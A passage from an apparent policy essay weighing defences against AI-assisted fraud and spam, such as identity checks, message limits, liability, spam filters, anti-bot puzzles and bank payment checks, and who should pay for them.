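Anderljung and Hazell discuss identity checks and volume limits, and Clymer and colleagues include identity checks in their example. Neither paper reports how much misuse these measures have prevented. A simple calculation suggests they work better together. If a gang pays $100 for a false identity and sends 100,000 messages from one account, the identity adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each message. With a limit of 1,000 messages per account, it adds ten cents. But the limit would also stop an honest company that sends 5,000 invoices, and a gang with an open-weight model could ignore both measures.

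Liability gives a company a reason to prevent frauds that no regulator has thought of. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which encourages financial institutions to invest in security. Making AI developers liable in the same way would be harder, because a court would have to trace a fraudulent letter to a particular model and decide how much the model had contributed to the loss.

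The 300-fold estimate comes from researchers at Microsoft and Google, and implies that anti-spam technology stops about 99.7% of spam. This is the best evidence for any measure in the table, but it concerns mass mailings. The German university's filter detected almost none of the simulated phishing emails.

Institutions can also strengthen their own defences. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send Idaho 1,001 comments on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them GPT-2 had written them. Partly in response, the federal government added anti-bot puzzles to its comment website. Anderljung and Hazell don't report whether this reduced fake comments, and the spam program AkiraBot later got past similar puzzles on business websites.

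### When the bottlenecks fail

AI agents that handle several stages of a crime can make many more attempts. The tool built by Heiding and colleagues automatically researched its targets and wrote and sent the emails, and its profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, 100 get through when criminals make 10,000 attempts, but 10,000 get through when agents make a million. A fixed cap on withdrawals still limits the loss from each account, but agents may reach more accounts.

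In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI too, and that giving them powerful tools often shifts the balance in their favour. For example, they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. This argument works well for software but is weaker for fraud, because warning one person about a scam doesn't protect the next person who hears the same story.

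Some harms need no mass distribution. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the examples of fake sexual images of real people and scams with cloned voices. In one such scam, an employee transferred 220,000 euros because he thought his boss had authorised it. A check on the payment might have prevented that loss, but no such check helps a woman whose former partner threatens to publish a fake intimate picture of her. Narayanan and Kapoor point to laws and to services that remove such images from social media, but concede that these defences aren't enough. When thousands of letters overload a public office, the bottleneck is the officials' attention, and the letters do harm by using it up.

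Defences can also shut out legitimate users. Suppose one in 10,000 first payments to a new recipient is fraudulent, and a bank delays the 1% that look riskiest. If this catches half the frauds, in every million payments the bank stops 50 frauds and delays 9,950 honest payments, or 199 for each fraud. Anderljung and Hazell argue that defences close to the harm can usually be better targeted because they can use more facts. A bank can check the recipient's account history, for example, while a model has only a request for a letter to go on. The bank therefore makes fewer mistakes, but a mistake can still make a family miss the deadline for a house purchase.

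The most practical difficulty is paying for the defences. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on restricting AI models, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and cheaper training could make the restrictions useless. They prefer to spread defences across society. But they admit that criminals can adopt AI faster than large organisations do, that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little about it. Their argument gives governments a good reason to fund these defences, but it doesn't protect a small hospital until someone pays for them.
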